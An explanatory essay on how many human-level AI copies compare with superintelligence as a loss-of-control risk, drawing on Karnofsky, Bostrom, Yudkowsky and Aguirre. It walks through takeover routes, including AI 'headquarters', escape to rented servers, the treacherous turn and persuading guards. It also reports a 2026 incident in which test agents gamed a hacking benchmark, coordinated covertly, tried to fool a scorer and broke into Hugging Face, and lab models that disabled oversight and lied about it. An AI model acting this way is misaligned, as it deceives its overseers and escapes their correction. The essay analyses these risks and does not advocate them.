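# How the transition to superintelligence would differ from a world of many human-level AIs, and why loss of control becomes the main worry

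## What human-level AI, superintelligence and loss of control mean

Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person could do remotely at a computer. Superintelligence means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within a decade, and a growing number of researchers are studying what would follow, including whether people could lose control of the systems they build. The answer depends heavily on whether those systems are human-level or superintelligent, but public discussion often conflates the two.

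In the human-level scenario, a developer trains a system that works about as well as a competent engineer, lawyer or biologist, and can then run as many copies at once as it has chips for. A million copies might spend a day writing software, reviewing contracts and planning experiments. A skilled person could have produced any single piece of that work, and another could check it, given the time. In the superintelligence scenario, a system could do work that skilled people could neither produce nor fully check. It might design a new drug or the control software for a power grid, and the specialists who have to approve the design could test some of its effects but couldn't tell whether it is sound or what else it does.

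The workforce of AI copies could become enormous even if AI never got any smarter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy running today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth. This relies on the strong assumption that spending on chips keeps growing two and a half times a year for a decade. But even if investment stopped growing, they calculate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

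The technical literature usually calls human-level AI "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and superintelligence "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), but definitions vary. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international statement of research priorities, defines ASI as AI that can accomplish any cognitive work "far beyond human level". Genewein and colleagues instead compare ASI with large organisations of people. The choice of comparison matters because a system that outperforms every individual chemist might still be outperformed by a pharmaceutical company.

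### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform anything existing today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things other animals cannot.

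Bostrom gives extreme examples of how much a mind could gain from speed alone, without having any thought that a person could not have. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one. To that mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, a mind would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

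So the two scenarios overlap. A data centre full of fast human-level copies already counts as a speed superintelligence, and with enough copies, organised well enough, it also counts as a collective one. To meet Bostrom's definition of the collective form, the copies would have to outperform existing companies and scientific communities by a wide margin, which a few thousand running at ordinary speed would not do.

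Running an AI faster also doesn't have the same effect as running more copies of it. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra copies help most with work that can be split into parts, and they have to spend time communicating with each other. A large company can draft better procedures than any of its employees could alone, but it takes months to do so.

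The clearest difference between the two scenarios is the quality of the AI's thinking. When copies of a human-level AI produce too much work too fast, people can still inspect a sample, slow the process down or hire more reviewers. More time and more reviewers may not help if no reviewer can follow the work. This difference between the scenarios may not last, though. Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others and so indirectly achieve the same things. A large enough workforce of human-level AI researchers might produce a quality superintelligence, perhaps quickly, through an intelligence explosion (AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less).

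### A middle case

*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, describes a widely discussed scenario between the two. What Amodei calls "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The hardware that trained it can then run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. They can take on unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

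At ten times human speed, a copy that never sleeps does in one day what an employee does in thirty eight-hour days. At a hundred times human speed, it does three hundred days' work, which is more than a working year. A million copies running at ten times human speed would match thirty million workers. These figures apply only to work that consists of thinking and typing. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the copies use, may limit them. For example, faster copies would not shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

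This doesn't clearly belong to either scenario. Each copy outdoes the best people in most fields, which is more than human-level AI requires. But it's doubtful that each copy outdoes them by enough to be a superintelligence under the *Singapore Consensus* definition, since leading specialists could presumably still follow much of what a Nobel-level colleague was doing. The country as a whole probably qualifies as a superintelligence under a definition that compares AI with large organisations.

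Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it "chose to", and he treats whether it would choose to as the main question. He rejects both the idea that training will simply make AI obedient and the idea that it will inevitably make AI seek power. He argues that the second idea rests on abstract reasoning about incentives and that real models have proved messier. His essay covers five dangers: the systems act on aims of their own, terrorists use them, a government or company uses them to seize power, they throw large numbers of people out of work, and they change the world too fast for it to stay stable. Much of the later dispute is about whether the first danger should dominate the list for more capable systems.

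### Why "human level" is not a single moment

No system reaches human level in everything at once. In 2026, OpenAI presented what it described as a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Genewein and colleagues list it among the year's most advanced AI results, beside the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found in February that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and newer systems may have closed some of those gaps. The report calls this uneven profile "jagged". It complicates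 the two scenarios, because a system that finally matches a skilled person at the last ordinary task will probably have passed the best people long before at others, so the first human-level workforce would already be superhuman at some tasks. How dangerous that is depends on which tasks those are, since a system that is superhuman at hacking but poor at long-term planning poses a different problem from one with the opposite strengths.

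### Alignment, oversight and loss of control

An AI system is aligned when it aims at what its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it doesn't. Misalignment can arise without anyone wanting it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have known this from its training score, because both goals would have earned the same score.

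Control is distinct from alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but that a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safeguards are good enough. Those safeguards depend on oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, watch, judge and correct what an AI does. Alignment and oversight can therefore compensate for each other to some extent, so the worrying cases are those where both fail at once.

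Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The second condition matters more, since an agent that deletes the wrong files is only malfunctioning as long as somebody can stop it and restore them. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers sets a lower threshold, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

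Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when AI systems undermine human control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them, disabling safeguards or copying themselves to computers their developer does not run. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens in the world against human wishes. Passive loss of control can happen without any of this, if people hand over decisions because the systems are good at them and competitors are doing the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively. A finance ministry that let AI draft its budgets for fifteen years might still have the legal power to reject one but no staff who could write another. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish sudden from gradual loss of control. Active loss of control can be gradual too, because a system could undermine its overseers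 slowly.

Most of this literature never defines control itself, a gap that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, try to fill. On their definition, someone is in control who can choose goals that are realistic, but would not come about by themselves, and can then reach them dependably. Being in control then requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
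- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts.

AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work, even though no AI is in charge of the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and in some respects already have.

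This usefully corrects the assumption that if humans lose control, some AI must have gained it, and it especially helps explain the passive form. But the definition is broad. It covers both the end of human self-government and one of their own examples, an airline chatbot that promised discounts against company policy, so it cannot by itself show what changes when AI becomes superhuman. They allow for this by insisting that control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. The level that matters for comparing the two scenarios is humanity's ability to notice a serious mistake and reverse it.

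### How close current systems are

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must tend to use those capabilities against human control, and people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. In February 2026, they judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. But models also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. Experts disagreed widely about future outcomes, with some considering catastrophe implausible and others considering human extinction a real possibility.

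That judgement predates the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is best read as a judgement about the systems of 2025.

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without creating the danger, so this kind of evidence could stay weak even if the risk grew.

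### Five views of the transition

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what changes between the two scenarios. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that copies of human-level AI could overpower humanity by their numbers, so the danger does not depend on superintelligence. Others think superhuman ability creates a different kind of danger, because people can no longer check what the systems do or correct their mistakes afterwards. More hopeful writers see human-level systems as the best available help, because people could keep them under control and use them to make more capable successors safe. Sceptics doubt that greater intelligence brings control over the world, since power also depends on resources, institutions and the pace of physical events. Some expect people to hand over control gradually, to systems that may be neither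 hostile nor superhuman, before any AI could take it.

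## The view that many human-level copies could already overpower humanity

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. In his scenario, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if the whole world fought back. Earlier warnings about AI takeover usually involved a superintelligence that could, for example, invent weapons no human army could resist.

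Karnofsky asks who would win if people, for whatever reason, kept building human-level AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside whether AI systems would ever try this, and he gives no probability that it will happen. If the AI systems would win, he thinks people should already be worried, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation even if they tried.

On this view, a developer that has trained a human-level AI can run a very large number of copies, each with the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader. The copies earn money to pay for more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same computers. In time, their combined economy could match the human one. Humanity would then face a group with similar skills, similar or greater numbers and similar resources, which could be dangerous without being any cleverer than humans. Karnofsky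 compares this to another planet full of skilled people, about as populous as Earth and growing fast, trying to bring down human civilisation over the internet.

This argument avoids the common doubt that being much smarter than people would bring little extra power, because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan very well. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky said that anyone who doubts the idea of superintelligence can forget about it, and that the whole case for extreme concern still holds if AI never becomes smarter than a human. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

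But the case depends on speed. Karnofsky expects only months or years to pass between near-human-level AI and systems that advance science very quickly. He told Wiblin and Harris that if people could adapt to everything as it happened, he would be tempted to work on other problems. If an AI workforce took fifty years to grow, people would have many chances to learn from smaller failures.

### How many copies there could be

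Developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it, so the training hardware can run a great many copies afterwards. To estimate how many, Karnofsky used figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. He assumed that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The calculation has two steps:

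- 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time;
- 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year = about 300 million years.

So the computing power used to train the system could run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If training took a year, the same hardware could run all 300 million copies at once. Finishing the training in three months would require hardware four times as powerful, which could run 1.2 billion copies at once.

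The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that input to her estimate would cut the total to 30 million copy-years. He also assumes a fairly small training run, because he wanted to describe an early arrival. He notes that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would give a higher total. Her report was meant to set rough bounds, and he treated it as describing one system trained in one enormous run to make the example concrete. The calculation is weaker evidence for any particular number in 2036 than for the general point that, after a compute-heavy training run, each copy takes little compute to run.

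A newer estimate, based on existing hardware, comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. The paper allows for the tokens per working day to be ten times higher or lower, so its range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

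This isn't a forecast either. It assumes that expert-level AI researchers will exist and cost about as much to run as today's models, although they might need to generate far more text to reach that level. It also assumes that they would use all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for paying customers.

The two estimates use different units, too. Karnofsky's copies run 24 hours a day, while Chan and colleagues count eight-hour working days. If each of Karnofsky's copies works at human speed, 300 million of them would do 900 million working days' worth of work every day, 45 times the newer estimate.

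Twenty million researchers would transform science, but they would equal only 0.4% of the world's working-age population. This means one company's present hardware could run far fewer copies than Karnofsky's argument needs, so the argument relies on further growth. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, from 20 million to 2 billion. Developers might use some of those gains to make the copies smarter instead of more numerous, which would move the scenario toward superintelligence.

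A large workforce also isn't necessarily useful, since copies have to coordinate their work and can't speed up physical trials or factories. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. These limits would slow the growth of the copies' wealth more than they would slow an attack on computer networks, which needs no factory.

The 2036 scenario also leaves out international politics. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has become cheaper since then, but a project near this scale would probably still involve governments, especially those of the United States and China. A government that expected its rival to catch up within a year or two might use the first copies for weapons, surveillance and control of raw materials before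 turning to the science and financial trading that Karnofsky describes. The rival might try to sabotage the project before it finished.

This makes it less likely that hundreds of millions of copies would spend an undisturbed year doing research for one company, but it doesn't make takeover less likely. A government might connect its AI to weapons and house it in fortified sites with their own power supply, which would be hard for anyone else to shut down. The government would also have less time to make the systems safe. The exact number of copies matters less in this scenario, since a smaller number with access to an army could be just as dangerous.

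### Whether the copies would act together

A large number of copies is dangerous only if they cooperate. If 300 million copies each did a separate job for a separate customer, they would be a workforce rather than an opposing side. The copies would all have the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. This could make cooperation easier or harder.

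Copies of the same AI could find it easier to coordinate because they would share whatever general aims and habits training had produced. If one copy would work against its developer in a certain situation, other copies in that situation probably would too. They could also predict each other's reasoning well and would need less time than strangers to build trust.

On the other hand, copies with the same weights can have opposing goals. One copy might prepare a company's bid for a contract while another prepares a competitor's. Their instructions and experience would also differ. Because copies tend to make the same mistakes, a thousand of them might all miss an error that one outsider would notice.

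The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on site at OpenAI and reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier report supplied Karnofsky's figures, work for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

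OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the method it allows. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

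The agents appear to have done this to get a better test score. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to learn how it worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

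The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read their records, an idea they had taken from a paper about the test. They could have got full marks by handing in answers they had worked out within hours of making contact. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and they did not correct the mistake despite their numbers and constant messages.

The agents otherwise cooperated impressively. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. A few did so under pressure from agents whose assigned role was to recruit volunteers. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved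 things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

The agents also ran into problems common in large organisations. So many messages piled up in one place that some agents set up separate mailboxes. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. These problems appeared with about a thousand agents, and they could be much worse with millions.

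The most worrying finding, given Karnofsky's argument, may be that no agent told a human, because a plot involving millions of copies could fail if even one in a thousand reported it. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time soon took part. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to participate. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people. Some saw no obvious way to do it, so a simple reporting channel might have changed the result.

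The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power. The agents collected passwords and gained access to computers because these might help them pass a test. The agent that had handed out so many assignments seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no link to its own task. The agents tried hard to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but their reasoning rarely mentioned hiding from people. None of this resembles a plan to take power, although Hugging Face still had to deal with hundreds of intruders.

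The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model may have made the agents' motives look better, and their coordination more impressive, than they were.

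### Bodies, off switches, rivals and warnings

A common objection to Karnofsky's argument is that AI systems have no bodies. Karnofsky replies that they could pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely. This is plausible on a small scale, since people already do paid work for employers they have never met. It is less clear that AI systems could recruit thousands of people for a war against humanity without anyone exposing them. The July agents did nothing on that scale. One of them considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents for their consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it on the grounds that the email would manipulate someone outside the test.

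A more serious objection is that people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks the AI systems would first set up an "AI headquarters" where they could run safely. Human allies could rent servers for them. The systems could also hide on a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work, or offer to help a government in return for protection. From there, they could earn money, add computers and build weapons until people hesitated to attack them, as countries hesitate to attack a small but well-armed state.

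Running only a few copies would not remove the risk either. In a world with plenty of unused computing power, one escaped system could rent or break into some of it and copy itself. Karnofsky quotes Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Shutting down the agents did work in July. In the early hours of 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including the most important ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. But stopping the copies did not change how the model behaved. OpenAI had wiped an earlier unauthorised message board on 6 July, and when it restarted its experiments the following evening, new agents were contacting each other again within a day.

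The July agents also ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so they had far less protection than Karnofsky's scenario requires. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Until then, an off switch is a good defence, provided somebody notices the problem and is willing to lose the work the copies are doing.

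Others expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check, because if many companies and governments have their own AI, no single system should be able to defeat all the others. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AI systems sided with each other against people, because only the total strength of each side would then matter.

This reply assumes that different misaligned systems would cooperate, but they might have incompatible goals, and one could gain by exposing the other. The July attack involved two different models, which ran about 95% and 5% of the agents, so the cooperation wasn't limited to identical copies. But OpenAI had built both models, and their agents were trying to beat the same test, so the attack is weak evidence about whether an American company's AI would conspire with a Chinese one.

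Karnofsky himself sees some hope in a balance of power. He described to Wiblin and Harris a future in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. For this to work, most AI systems would have to be trustworthy, or at least untrustworthy in different ways. If the leading companies all used similar training methods and their systems ended up with the same hidden flaw, having more companies would add little protection. It would also help less if one company gained a long lead. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else, and hundreds of millions of extra workers might be enough to outperform everyone else for a while.

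The last common objection is that people would see warning signs and act in time. Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have been keeping quiet start fighting once they see that enough others will join them. AI systems that wanted to take over would mostly behave well until they had a real chance. A few would get caught stealing or lying, but this wouldn't persuade the world to stop using AI.

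The weeks before the July attack partly fit this expectation, since people noticed a warning and responded to it, but not strongly enough to prevent something worse. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and tried to fix the weakness it found. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

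Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the attack as a warning shot and reported researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The comparison with a revolution is limited, though, because these agents weren't hiding their intentions until they could win, and they left a long written record of what they were doing. Both differences make them easier to learn from than the patient conspirators in Karnofsky's scenario would be.

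### What people would still have on their side

People would keep an important advantage against human-level opponents because they could understand what the opponents were doing. In six days on site, three investigators worked out who had coordinated the July attack, what the agents hoped to gain and where they had gone wrong. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to search them. Once they had found the relevant passages, they could understand the agents' plans.

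Developers could also test the copies. Because they have the model's weights, they can put a copy in a staged situation where cheating or escaping looks possible and watch what it does. A human-level system might suspect a trap, but it would be no better at spotting one than the skilled people who set it.

Finally, people could anticipate what the copies might try. Security teams already ask how they would break into their own systems, and then fix the weaknesses they find. Against human-level AI, they would have to do this for far more attackers, who would work day and night and share every discovery. The security teams might be too slow, but a skilled person could have thought of any plan the copies came up with first.

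## The view that superhuman ability makes the danger different in kind

A superintelligence's best plans might be ones no person would think of, so security teams couldn't prepare for them as they could for the plans of human-level attackers. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Anthony Aguirre think this makes superintelligence a different kind of danger from a very large number of copies of a human-level AI.

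Proponents of this view make claims of different strength. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats catastrophe as a plausible default unless someone works out in advance how to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, mainly argues that people could not control a superintelligence, regardless of what it went on to do.

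Aguirre distinguishes the two scenarios most clearly. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he allows that AI as capable as a human expert might be manageable, because the world already more or less manages many smart people with plans of their own. Karnofsky could answer that the world has never had to manage hundreds of millions of them working together. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms all human experts combined. In another chapter, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

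### What would change above human level

Nobody can give an example of a plan that no human could think of, so these writers rely on comparisons. Yudkowsky often uses chess, where a beginner playing a top program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, since both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck. He has also compared humanity's position to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. An eleventh-century commander could prepare for a larger army or taller siege towers, but not for aircraft.

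New technology would be hard to judge even if people could read the plans. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an air conditioner design sent back to the Middle Ages. A skilled smith might build it from the instructions and still be surprised when cold air came out, because it relies on a link between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. The smith could learn what the machine does by running it, but if people tested a new organism or a new kind of weapon that way, they might learn what it does too late to prevent the harm.

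Institutions would also have less time to respond. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of whether AI should have legal personality, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. It adds that advanced agents in finance or defence could amplify risks faster than the law can respond. If a regulator took one week to respond to a system running at fifty times human speed, the system would have had the equivalent of almost a year to act.

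Human-level copies could run that fast too, but people could later study what the copies had done and make a rule against it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain why this may fail with a superintelligence. People can contest a power over them only if they can tell when it interferes with them arbitrarily, which requires cognitive abilities similar to its own. For example, a parliamentary committee could not find that a system had abused its position if no committee member could tell abuse from good management.

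### From superior ability to takeover

Bostrom tries to say which abilities would matter most. He names six tasks, and says that a system which is far enough ahead of people at one of them has the corresponding "cognitive superpower":

- intelligence amplification, or making itself smarter;
- strategising, or reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents;
- social manipulation, which could win over guards, voters or governments;
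- hacking, which could bring in money, computers and control of machinery;
- technology research, which could produce weapons and surveillance systems;
- economic productivity, which could pay for all the rest.

A system wouldn't need all six at the start. One that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the others, so leaving hacking out of its training would give only limited protection.

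These abilities could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether any system gets that far ahead depends on how long the rise from human level to superintelligence takes. If it takes a few days, a project with a three-month lead will finish before its rivals begin. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side, and none may be able to defeat the rest. The leader also has to stop everyone else from building the same thing. As *Keep the Future Human* points out, rival governments would see this coming, and some of them have nuclear weapons. They might attack first, which could prevent a takeover but cause a catastrophic war.

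The usual explanation for why a system would want such an advantage is instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. A system is also more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that proponents of this view therefore think switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible, because the system would never let anyone change its aims.

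Yudkowsky and Soares add that the goals would almost certainly be wrong, because developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing its goals. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly odd goals would not need humans and would use the resources they live on. Developers would also get only one real try, like engineers who can test every part of a space probe on the ground but can't bring it back when something fails in flight.

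### The treacherous turn

The system in Bostrom's takeover scenario behaves well until it is strong enough to win, then strikes without warning, like the quiet revolutionaries in Karnofsky's comparison. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn and adds that the system would get better at behaving well as it got smarter.

The possibility of such a turn makes good behaviour very hard to interpret. If a trustworthy system and a patient, untrustworthy one each pass a safety test 99 times in 100, a pass is no evidence of which one the developer has.

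The turn can also happen without lying. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to please its sponsor. While it isn't very clever, it can do this only by being helpful. Later it discovers that putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work much better. Its goal never changed, and an honest answer about that goal would have reassured people earlier.

Superhuman ability makes the most difference to how patiently a system can wait for the right moment to attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a system rationally attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success and judges that chance fairly well. Suppose a system values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It should act only once its chance of winning exceeds 60%, and it may do better to wait longer if its chances are still improving.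 Human-level systems would often misjudge their chances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Some human-level systems would presumably try too early and fail, and people would learn from it. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, so its developers might get no warning.

This affects both kinds of remedy that Bostrom considers, which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve people's interests. But the treacherous turn makes it hard to check whether motivation selection has worked, and a confined system might persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky tested this in the early 2000s in a series of text conversations, playing a confined AI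 while someone else played its guard. He persuaded some of the guards to release him, but never published the conversations. His success makes it easier to believe that a far more persuasive system could do the same.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, keeps control apart from alignment, which he considers a vague term that people often confuse with it. A perfectly aligned system might do what is good for people without anyone being able to steer it. He requires five things for meaningful human control:

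- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it aims at;
- behavioural boundaries, so that there are things it will not do;
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular decision;
- emergency shutdown, so that they can turn it off.

Some of these require much more understanding than others. People can switch off a machine they don't understand, but being able to override its decisions is of little use if they can't tell which ones are bad.

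Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. People would lose a conflict with a faster, more strategic and more capable system, whatever restrictions they had placed on it at the start. This argument assumes that the system is motivated to get around the restrictions, and it is much weaker if the system isn't.

His second argument drops that assumption. Even with perfect alignment, he says, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. He imagines the chief executive of a fast-growing company who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the staff. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten working weeks. As Jack Clark of Anthropic describes the story in his newsletter (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the company develops well-meaning ways to route decisions around an executive who is hardly ever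 available. Nobody has rebelled, and the executive can still give orders, but most of them concern matters the staff settled weeks ago.

The third argument is that people would fail to use good control methods even if they had them, because developers race each other, businesses save money by delegating to AI, and systems may spread on their own. It applies to human-level AI as well.

Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it, and that the first organisation to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. However, people might keep control of a formally verified system, one whose designers can prove mathematically that it has certain properties, if they developed it with extreme care and extended its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. His conclusion therefore applies to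 superintelligence built roughly as companies now build AI, not to every possible design.

### Whether the case rests on an analogy

Much of the support for the claim that superintelligence "cannot be controlled" comes from comparisons with weaker species. *Keep the Future Human* likens a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Aguirre writes that no plant has ever controlled a large company, and that there would likewise be no examples of people controlling superintelligences. But unlike the fern, people can design the system, choose its goals, test it at a small scale and read its records before it becomes superintelligent. The comparison assumes that none of this would help, which is what the two sides disagree about.

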